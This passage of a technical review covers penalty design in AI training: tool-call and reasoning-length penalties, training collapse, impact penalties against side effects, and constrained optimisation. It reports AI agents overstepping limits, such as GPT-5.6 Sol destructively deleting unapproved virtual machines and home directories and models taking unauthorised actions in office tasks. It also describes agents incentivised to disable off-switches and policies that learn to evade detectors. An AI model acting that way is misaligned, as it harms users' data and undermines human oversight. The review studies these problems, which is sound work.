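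CARE-PO protects against collapse by adding the original successful run to every group as a ninth attempt. In most groups this run is longer than the others and scores below average, so Ye and colleagues set its advantage to zero to keep training from discouraging it. If most of the model's own attempts fail, the added run scores above average and training reinforces it. Every group therefore contains an example of successful tool use, even if the agent has almost stopped calling tools. CARE-PO requires a successful run for every training task, whereas the gates need only a way to check the answers.

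Gates do not always remove the most obviously needless calls. After training with Chen and colleagues' method, a 7-billion-parameter model still made 1.01 calls per problem on GSM8K, barely fewer than the 1.08 it made after ordinary GRPO. Fang and Sun's result suggests that a model of this size can solve nearly all of these problems without a tool. The two models differed in their training data and tools, so the comparison does not show which method is better, but it does show that a method can lower the average number of calls across many tests and still leave needless calls on the easiest questions.

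## How is overlong reasoning penalised, and why does training sometimes collapse?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and every token takes computation. Designers can often classify a tool call as useful or redundant because it is a separate action. Reasoning is harder to classify because useful and redundant parts are mixed in continuous text, so most designs count tokens instead.

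### Why a reward for correct answers lets reasoning grow

A reward for correct answers alone does not penalise extra tokens or tool calls, so training makes longer attempts more common if they succeed even slightly more often. The first *DeepSeek-R1* model was trained with such a reward, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

The original form of GRPO also penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It averages each answer's update over the answer's tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 if it has 10,000. Dr. GRPO removes both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation.

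Training does not always make reasoning longer, though. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewarded the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B only for correct and properly formatted answers. Its average response length on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, while its accuracy stayed at 88.8%. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary GRPO shortened a 14-billion-parameter model's answers from 8,325 tokens to 6,975 and raised its accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4%. Both models already wrote long answers, and both teams set a lower token limit in training than in testing, which acts as a length penalty.

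Much of the text in long answers contributes little. Li and colleagues cut a model's reasoning into chunks and measured how much each chunk raised the probability of the correct answer. Only about 4% of chunks made a large difference, and these made up a smaller share of longer answers.

### Penalties on the whole answer

The simplest design subtracts the same amount for every token:

R = r − λ ℓ/L

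Here r is the task reward, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the token limit. With λ = 0.3 and L = 8,192, a correct answer earns 0.96 after 1,000 tokens and 0.85 after 4,096.

Another design penalises only answers that come close to the limit. The penalty is zero up to L − B tokens and then rises in a straight line to 1 at the limit:

P(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ − (L − B)) / B

If the limit is 16,000 tokens and the buffer B is 4,000, no penalty applies to the first 12,000 tokens, and an answer of 14,000 tokens has its reward reduced by 0.5. This discourages very long answers but does not train the model to shorten an 11,000-token answer to an easy question.

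Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 (2025) puts a target length n in the prompt and penalises the distance from it:

R = r − λ |ℓ − n|

With λ = 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. A variant, L1-Max, treats n as a maximum. The user can control the length but has to know how much reasoning a problem needs. In tests by Li and colleagues on six benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% with 11,733 tokens. The two L1 versions used about 4,900 tokens but scored 53.7% and 54.3%.

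The trainer can also estimate each problem's difficulty from the model's own attempts. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, multiply the near-limit penalty for a correct answer by the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. A correct answer that ends halfway through the buffer loses 0.06 if 2 of 16 attempts succeed, and 0.44 if 14 succeed. Wrong answers and answers cut off at the limit still receive the full penalty. The tool-call penalty that grows with the success rate on each question follows the same principle.

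They trained a 15-billion-parameter model with each version of the penalty. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer on tests of mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.3%, 16,600 | 68.8%, 10,500 | 76.4%, 3,500 | 61.4%, 14,900 |
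| Fixed penalty | 71.7%, 11,100 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 67.7%, 7,000 |
| Scaled by success rate | 78.3%, 11,300 | 69.8%, 5,800 | 77.3%, 1,900 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The scaled penalty improved accuracy on all four tests, with slightly longer answers. The largest gain was on AIME, which has only 30 problems, while the 1.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro was measured on about 12,000. On the AIME problems that were hardest for the fixed-penalty model, the scaled-penalty model wrote longer answers and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. On the easiest ones, its correct answers were 6% shorter.

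### Penalties on individual steps

A penalty on the whole answer gives every token the same advantage, so it discourages a crucial calculation as much as a third check of the result. Li and colleagues' method, SWAP, puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least.

The trainer divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step k, it measures vₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. The step's gain is gₖ = vₖ − vₖ₋₁. If an answer has ℓ tokens and the median correct answer in its group has m, the total penalty is

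P = max(0, ℓ − m) / m

The trainer divides the penalty P among the steps in proportion to exp(−gₖ/T), where gₖ is the gain from step k and T sets how unequal the shares are. Suppose m is 2,000 and an answer has 3,000 tokens, so P = 0.5. If the answer has three steps with gains of 1, 0 and 0, then at T = 1 their penalties are 0.08, 0.21 and 0.21. A step also earns a reward when it raises v above its previous highest value, so restating a conclusion earns nothing. The trainer applies these step penalties and rewards only to correct answers.

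The table compares several versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, penalty on the whole answer | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and step gains, no penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with a static penalty on each step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| The same, with excess length shared equally among steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
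| The same, with excess length shared by gain (SWAP) | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Most of SWAP's gain in accuracy came from rewarding correctness and useful steps, since the version without a penalty had already gained 3.4 of the 4.2 points. The penalty mainly reduced token use. Sharing the penalty according to gain, rather than equally, shortened answers by a further 21% and barely changed accuracy.

The static penalty kept the original model's accuracy with 71% fewer tokens, which may suit a developer with limited computation. However, accuracy was 3 points lower on average, and 7.3 points lower on AIME 2024, than with training without a penalty.

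Classifying steps by their role has saved far fewer tokens. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) adjusted an existing token-level penalty, reducing it by up to 10% on chunks that reason about the problem or its constraints and raising it by 10% on chunks with exact repetitions. Answers became 3.1% shorter, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, with accuracy unchanged at about 62.1%. Such small adjustments were unlikely to have a large effect.

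Shorter reasoning is less useful for oversight if it no longer shows how the model reached its answer. In the most relevant test, Li and colleagues took 570 correct answers, deleted a late step and had the model continue without it. Deleting a high-gain step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random step by 5.5 and a low-gain step by 1.3. The steps that SWAP protects therefore affect the answer. The test did not compare reasoning before and after training, so it cannot show whether shortening made the reasoning less faithful.

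Pardinas and colleagues compared their model's reasoning before and after training, using another language model to divide it into steps. The number of steps was about the same, but the steps in correct answers had 35% fewer tokens after training. The model seems to have learned to word its steps more briefly instead of leaving them out, although this does not show that the written steps produced the answer.

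### Letting the user choose the effort

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses length penalties to offer different levels of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes: one without visible reasoning, one with high effort and one with maximum effort. The company trained separate specialist models for the modes, with different length penalties and context windows, then trained a single model to imitate them.

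*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces the modes with an effort number b from 1 to 100 in the prompt. During training, an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens loses

min( C_max, k(b) ℓ / L_norm ), where k(b) = k₀ exp( −(b − b_min)/τ )

L_norm is a reference length, C_max caps the penalty and b_min is the lowest effort level used in training. Each increase of τ in effort divides the penalty per token by e (about 2.7). The trainer compares an answer only with others for the same prompt and effort level, and subtracts their mean reward. Also dividing by the standard deviation would cancel k(b) whenever all the answers were correct.

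The exponential form makes the best length grow in a straight line with effort, under one assumption about how reasoning helps. Let p(ℓ) be the probability of solving a given problem after ℓ tokens, and suppose the benefit of another token fades exponentially:

p′(ℓ) = a exp(−ℓ/s)

The number a is the benefit of the first token, and s sets how slowly the benefit fades. Below the cap, the best length ℓ* is where another token adds as much to the probability of success as it costs:

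a exp(−ℓ*/s) = k(b) / L_norm

Substituting the formula for k(b) and taking logarithms gives

ℓ* = s log( a L_norm / k₀ ) + (s/τ)(b − b_min)

Only the last term depends on b, so each point of effort adds s/τ tokens. If the benefit of a token halves every 3,000 tokens and the penalty halves every 20 points of effort, 20 more points make 3,000 more tokens worthwhile. The search agent that chose its number of searches in advance followed the same rule, since each halving of λ made one more search worthwhile.

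Raising the effort from 25 to 100 used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, and success on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. The extra length varied between tasks, as expected from the derivation when s differs between problems. Answers to AIME 2026 grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400, or about 91 tokens per point of effort. Answers to the much harder MathArena Apex grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, or 760 per point, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%.

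The measured curve is not straight, however. Effort levels between 60 and 80 used less than half as many tokens as the maximum, whereas a straight line between the end points would put effort 80 at about 84%. For agents, the last step up to 100 made runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improved results only marginally. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* presents the derivation as an approximation, partly because the instruction itself can change how the model reasons and because further tokens add no penalty once an answer reaches the cap.

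Using more tokens also did not always bring more success. When the model worked as a coding agent in three software frameworks, every increase in the effort setting lengthened its runs, but success often levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings.

### When answers become too short

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B under 11 reward designs, with the same data, the same settings and groups of 16 attempts. In their most controlled comparison, the reward was

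R = 1 + α (1 − ℓ/L) for a correct answer

R = −η (1 − ℓ/L) for a wrong answer

with α = 0.3 and L = 8,192. The first line gives correct answers a bonus for being short. The weight η (β in the paper) sets the size of the length term on wrong answers. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the model began at 88.8% and 5,553 tokens.

| Step | η = 0, first run | η = 0, second run | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.10 |
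|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

With a length term weighted at only 0.01 on wrong answers, accuracy ended at 65.8%. But one of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers ended lower, at 59.6%. The other kept most of its accuracy on MATH-500 but fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of 674 problems.

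These short answers did not earn a higher reward. On the MATH-500 figures, the second run without a length term on wrong answers earned an average reward of about 1.05 at step 400 and 0.76 at step 1,200. Its training had therefore moved away from a better policy it had already found, as in the earlier cases where agents stopped using tools. Three of the four collapsed runs regained 3 to 6 points of accuracy over the last 200 steps, so the damage may not have been permanent.

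### How group normalisation amplifies a length term

Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a penalty's weight when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. Suppose four answers are all wrong, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, and a length penalty has a weight of 0.01. Their rewards differ by at most 0.006, but after the division their advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the standard deviation is about 0.45, so a reward difference of 0.006 changes the advantage by only about 0.01.

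Groups with only wrong answers are rare. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 2.8% of groups. Groups with only correct answers are more common on easier problems. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, they make up 19% of groups, and in them the division also amplifies the bonus for short answers. If two correct answers have 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, their rewards differ by 0.037 but their advantages are +1 and −1, so the division has multiplied the difference by about 55, compared with about 2 in a mixed group. Relative to mixed groups, all-correct groups therefore push the model towards short answers about 25 times as strongly as the reward specifies.

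This pressure does not weaken as answers shrink, because the division gives even trivial differences in length a full-sized update. Answers of 100 and 200 tokens also get advantages of +1 and −1. The advantage is still limited in size. Lee and colleagues' own equation gives exactly 1 for two answers of different length, and with 16 answers no advantage can exceed about 3.9. This contradicts their argument that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge.

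### Which answers did the length term penalise?

The paper's equations are inconsistent about whether the length term for wrong answers penalises short or long reasoning. The main formula and the appendix's list of exact formulas both subtract η(1 − ℓ/L). This penalty is largest for a wrong answer with almost no reasoning and falls to zero at the length limit, so it encourages longer wrong answers. The analysis of the collapse and the proof in the appendix instead assume a penalty that grows with length. Only the training code could show which version ran.

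The results fit the listed formulas slightly better. Among the four runs that collapsed, those with larger η had longer answers at step 400, and the run with the largest η collapsed last. If those formulas are right, the term on wrong answers slowed the collapse and something else must have caused it, most likely the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared. However, the run that did not collapse had η = 0 and the longest answers at step 400, and there was only one run at each of the other weights, so the order could be due to chance.

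The case against length terms on wrong answers is weak in other ways too. Four of the five runs collapsed, and if η made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that the one survivor was among the two runs with η = 0. Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues count eight collapses out of eight with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one out of six for the other designs, but those six include training with no length term at all. Collapse can also happen without a length term on wrong answers. In Lee and colleagues' list of formulas, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, yet it fell to 55.8% with 1,005 tokens.

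### Ways to prevent collapse

Lee and colleagues propose a method called ACOER, which gives the bonus only to correct answers and adapts it during training. It compares each answer's length with 85% of the recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed limit. The weight α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at each update while accuracy holds. If accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over 100 steps, α falls by 5% instead. (The printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number for any correct answer more than 2% longer than the recent average, so anyone using it has to add a limit.)

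With ACOER, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. It kept its original accuracy on OlympiadBench but lost 3.8 points on the hardest level of MATH-500. This is one run of one small model, and a fixed bonus also avoided collapse in one of two runs, so there is too little evidence to show that ACOER is reliable.

Other designs avoid the amplification. For example, Liu and colleagues scaled advantages across the whole batch and dropped prompts whose answers all had the same result. A penalty that applies only near the length limit also helps, because length stops affecting rewards once every answer to a problem is short enough to avoid the penalty.

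The evidence from larger models is indirect. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size and say their findings need checking at 7 billion parameters or more. Pardinas and colleagues applied the full near-limit penalty to wrong answers when training a 15-billion-parameter model, and its average reward rose in all five training domains. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also applies its penalty to wrong answers. Both cases count against the claim that such penalties generally lead to collapse, but neither varied the penalty on wrong answers to test the explanation.

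Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, left out the division by the standard deviation when they trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to choose among given options. They rewarded reasoning that improved the model's probabilities for the options and subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond a soft budget, whether or not the choice was correct. Reasoning of eight tokens or fewer received zero reward. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model often repeated itself until it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, and only 45.9% of its attempts finished. After training, with a budget of 3,072 tokens, 93.9% finished, the average length fell from 2,494 tokens to 868, and accuracy on held-out questions stayed at about 80%. None of the three models collapsed, but their training differed from that of Qwen3-1.7B in task, reward and model size, so this does not show that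 leaving out the division prevented a collapse.

Training software can create a length penalty by accident. If the trainer restarts interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter ones. *DeepSeek-V4* describes saving every token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. Short answers also dominate the first batches when the trainer collects answers as they finish, and the *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* system can discard some of these short answers.

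Even without a collapse, a tight budget can damage the reasoning that hard problems need. Zhuang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, counting a pair only if the model got both right. A budget of 512 tokens lowered its score from 60.4% to 52.9% but did not lower its accuracy on ordinary held-out questions. A budget of 3,072 tokens left the score at 59.9%. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems that had previously taken the model fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095.

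## Can penalties stop an agent from causing side effects?

Designers can easily count an agent's tool calls and tokens, but they may not anticipate all the damage it can do. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the reward includes no penalty for breaking it, so the agent walks into it. A *side effect* is a change like this one, which the task does not require and the designer does not want.

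The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need others for scratched floors, deleted files and everything else that could go wrong. An *impact penalty* covers change in general. After each action, the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ d(s′, b)

where s′ is the state it has reached, b is a *baseline* state and d measures how far s′ deviates from b. A quantiliser limits expected harm without measuring change at all, whereas an impact penalty works only as well as the designer's choice of b and d.

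Some tasks need irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. A strict ban on such changes would rule out the omelette however high its reward. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few steps saved by a shorter path do not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

### How to measure a change

One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. With no discount, this is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever getting from x to y. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

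d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(b, y) − R(s′, y), 0 )

Suppose the room is three squares wide and two deep. The agent has to get from one end of the front row to the other, and the vase stands between them. The agent can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. It can reach all 11 while the vase is intact, but only 6 after breaking it. Breaking the vase therefore has a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45, and walking round it has a deviation of 0.

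If the agent earns 1 for arriving and loses 0.05 per step, the direct path earns 0.90 and the path around the vase earns 0.80. A single penalty of 0.45λ for breaking the vase makes the agent go around it when λ is above 0.22.

Relative reachability grows with the amount of damage but soon levels off. In a room with many vases on shelves, breaking a vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the deviation, the second 0.25 and the tenth only 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which could reduce this problem.

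Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent never collects these rewards. Its reward for the task becomes

r(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a. The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

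AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. If the designers were about to shut the agent down, it could earn more of every auxiliary reward by disabling its off-switch than by doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

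### What should the agent's effects be compared with?

A penalty that uses the obvious baseline, the starting state, also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this penalty takes it off the belt before the person can eat it.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own useful work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another gridworld, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step.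 The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. This penalises the agent only once for rescuing the vase, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the trainer can simulate what would happen next in both cases if the agent did nothing more.

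Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.67. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
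| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The table supports using the stepwise baseline and penalising gains more strongly than it supports choosing AUP over relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test with those two changes.

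A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays switched on, with a discount of 0.996, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, but it would be about 250 if the trainer simulated the shutdown.

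Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of baseline and measure in three gridworlds. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure both did well in all three. The researchers chose the weight for each penalty using the true score, which a designer usually cannot see.

### When doing nothing is the wrong standard

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the stepwise baseline removes an agent's incentive to offset its effects even when it should. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards saves the vase but does not cancel the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

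Lindner and colleagues discuss a 2020 proposal to use the ordinary inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent while the task remains complete. The agent would then close the door but leave the rescued vase off the belt. They object that many tasks have no clear end, that a large enough continuing reward could outweigh the penalty for new side effects, and that the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from other changes, which it may undo. This works only if the designer has such a model and the task has a definite goal.

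Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car stops acting, the car will probably crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seat makes no difference, so the agent gets no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a safer default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

### SafeLife

Relative reachability requires an estimate for every pair of states, which is impractical outside small worlds. AUP needs only one set of value estimates per auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states.

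*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. In the experiments, it earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measured how much their final arrangement differed from what it would have been without the agent.

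Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward each action would let it earn. Finally, it trained on the task with a penalty whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty.

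| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns among a few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The exact figures depend on the levels. In a second set of runs on the first task, the agent with AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. Side effects in these runs tended to increase with the number of levels, although the agent with AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent. The main experiments also tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

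Training with the penalty produced a better policy on two of the tasks, as training with some length penalties has. Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP guided the agent towards useful behaviour, as reward shaping does.

Another, simpler penalty depended on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks, but the agent earned less reward than with AUP on all four. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

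AUP earns more reward partly because it hardly penalises changes the agent can easily reverse. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.97, a move the agent can undo in one step changes any auxiliary value by at most 1, while an irreversible move can change it by up to 33.

### Why the weight is hard to choose

When Turner and colleagues raised the final penalty weight in SafeLife to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. They increased the weight gradually during training because a strong early penalty can cause collapse, as penalties on tool calls can.

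In the 2019 gridworlds, doing nothing was optimal when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and the agent never went to the goal. Reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty for reaching the goal was therefore λ, which left a reward of 1 − λ.

The 2019 paper suggests that a designer can start with a high penalty weight, λ, and lower it until the agent does the task. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that a designer lowering λ in fixed steps goes straight from an inactive agent to a harmful one. They expect this to be worst in chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement eventually changes a great deal. A possible solution is to compare the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the agent's action, so that random disturbances average out. The SafeLife results give some reason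 for optimism, because the agent completed its tasks even though the environment's patterns are chaotic.

Some impact measures fail however heavily the penalty is weighted. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each tonne of waste. One process releases one tonne of toxic waste, and another releases three tonnes of oxygen for the same output. The agent prefers the toxic process at any positive weight, unless the weight is so high that the agent shuts down the plant. The measure needs to include how bad each change is, which brings back part of the problem that impact penalties were meant to avoid.

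Turner and colleagues' results suggest that designers may not need a full list of harms, since five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate gridworld. Turner and colleagues also suggest using goals from earlier training, such as handling vases or keeping a room clean, to make the agent sensitive to anything that affects those goals. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent ask a person before acting when the penalty is high.

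### Unrequested actions by language agents

Language agents also cause side effects while doing what a user asked. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but does unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of runs, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, so a reward for success alone would reinforce these actions too. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other tasks.

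OpenAI has trained its coding agents to avoid a common side effect, undoing a user's edits. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. An agent that reverts these edits makes the same mistake as the one that took the sushi off the belt, because it undoes a change someone else made.

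OpenAI measured how well its models avoided destructive actions. It later added a harder test, in which a model had to undo its own changes after a long run while keeping the user's. The correct result is the inaction baseline, the state the files would be in if only the user had edited them.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
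| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

It is hard to tell how much the training helped, because successive models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it. The next model improved much more, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes both the same training and extra prompts telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits.

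Doing well on the first test did not guarantee success on the harder one, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training aimed at this problem. GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at undoing its own changes but only slightly better at preserving the user's work.

OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.6 cautious through training rather than extra prompts, while also making it more autonomous. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest version, Sol, scores 0.83 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. When a run counted only if the model also completed the task correctly, both scored 0.44. The combined score is more informative because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance.

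Outside this test, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that users had not asked for. In one case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without the user's approval, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish and to treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed, and says serious cases remain rare. Training a model to protect a user's edits does not necessarily teach it to protect everything else, which is why researchers wanted a general penalty.

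OpenAI also trains its models to ask for confirmation before risky actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on tests involving financial transactions and 0.99 on those involving high-stakes communication. This training helps only if the model recognises that it should ask, as the example of the virtual machines shows.

The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have improved. OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from penalties in training. Penalties may also teach a policy to avoid detection if they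 apply only to what a detector flags.

Developers can also place external restrictions on an agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions one system that gives each tool call only the permissions it needs and another that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Such restrictions can prevent accidents as well as deliberate overreach. The Decoder reports that in a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 mishandled the variable that stores the home directory's location and deleted user files, including whole home directories. The users had given the model full access and turned off the sandbox, the isolated environment that normally limits which files it can change.

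## When is a fixed limit better than a fixed weight?

Setting a limit lets a designer state the acceptable number of tool calls, tokens or side effects before training, which then searches for a penalty weight that meets it. If the designer fixes the weight instead, they find out only after training how many remain. The standard reference on decision processes with such limits is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Below, R(π) is a policy's expected task reward over a run and C(π) is its expected cost, which must not exceed the limit d.

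### How training finds the weight

The usual method combines the reward and the limit in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

The solution is the policy with the highest L when λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is set for each policy to the non-negative value that minimises L. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers L without bound, which rules that policy out. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is equivalent to maximising the objective with an ordinary penalty.

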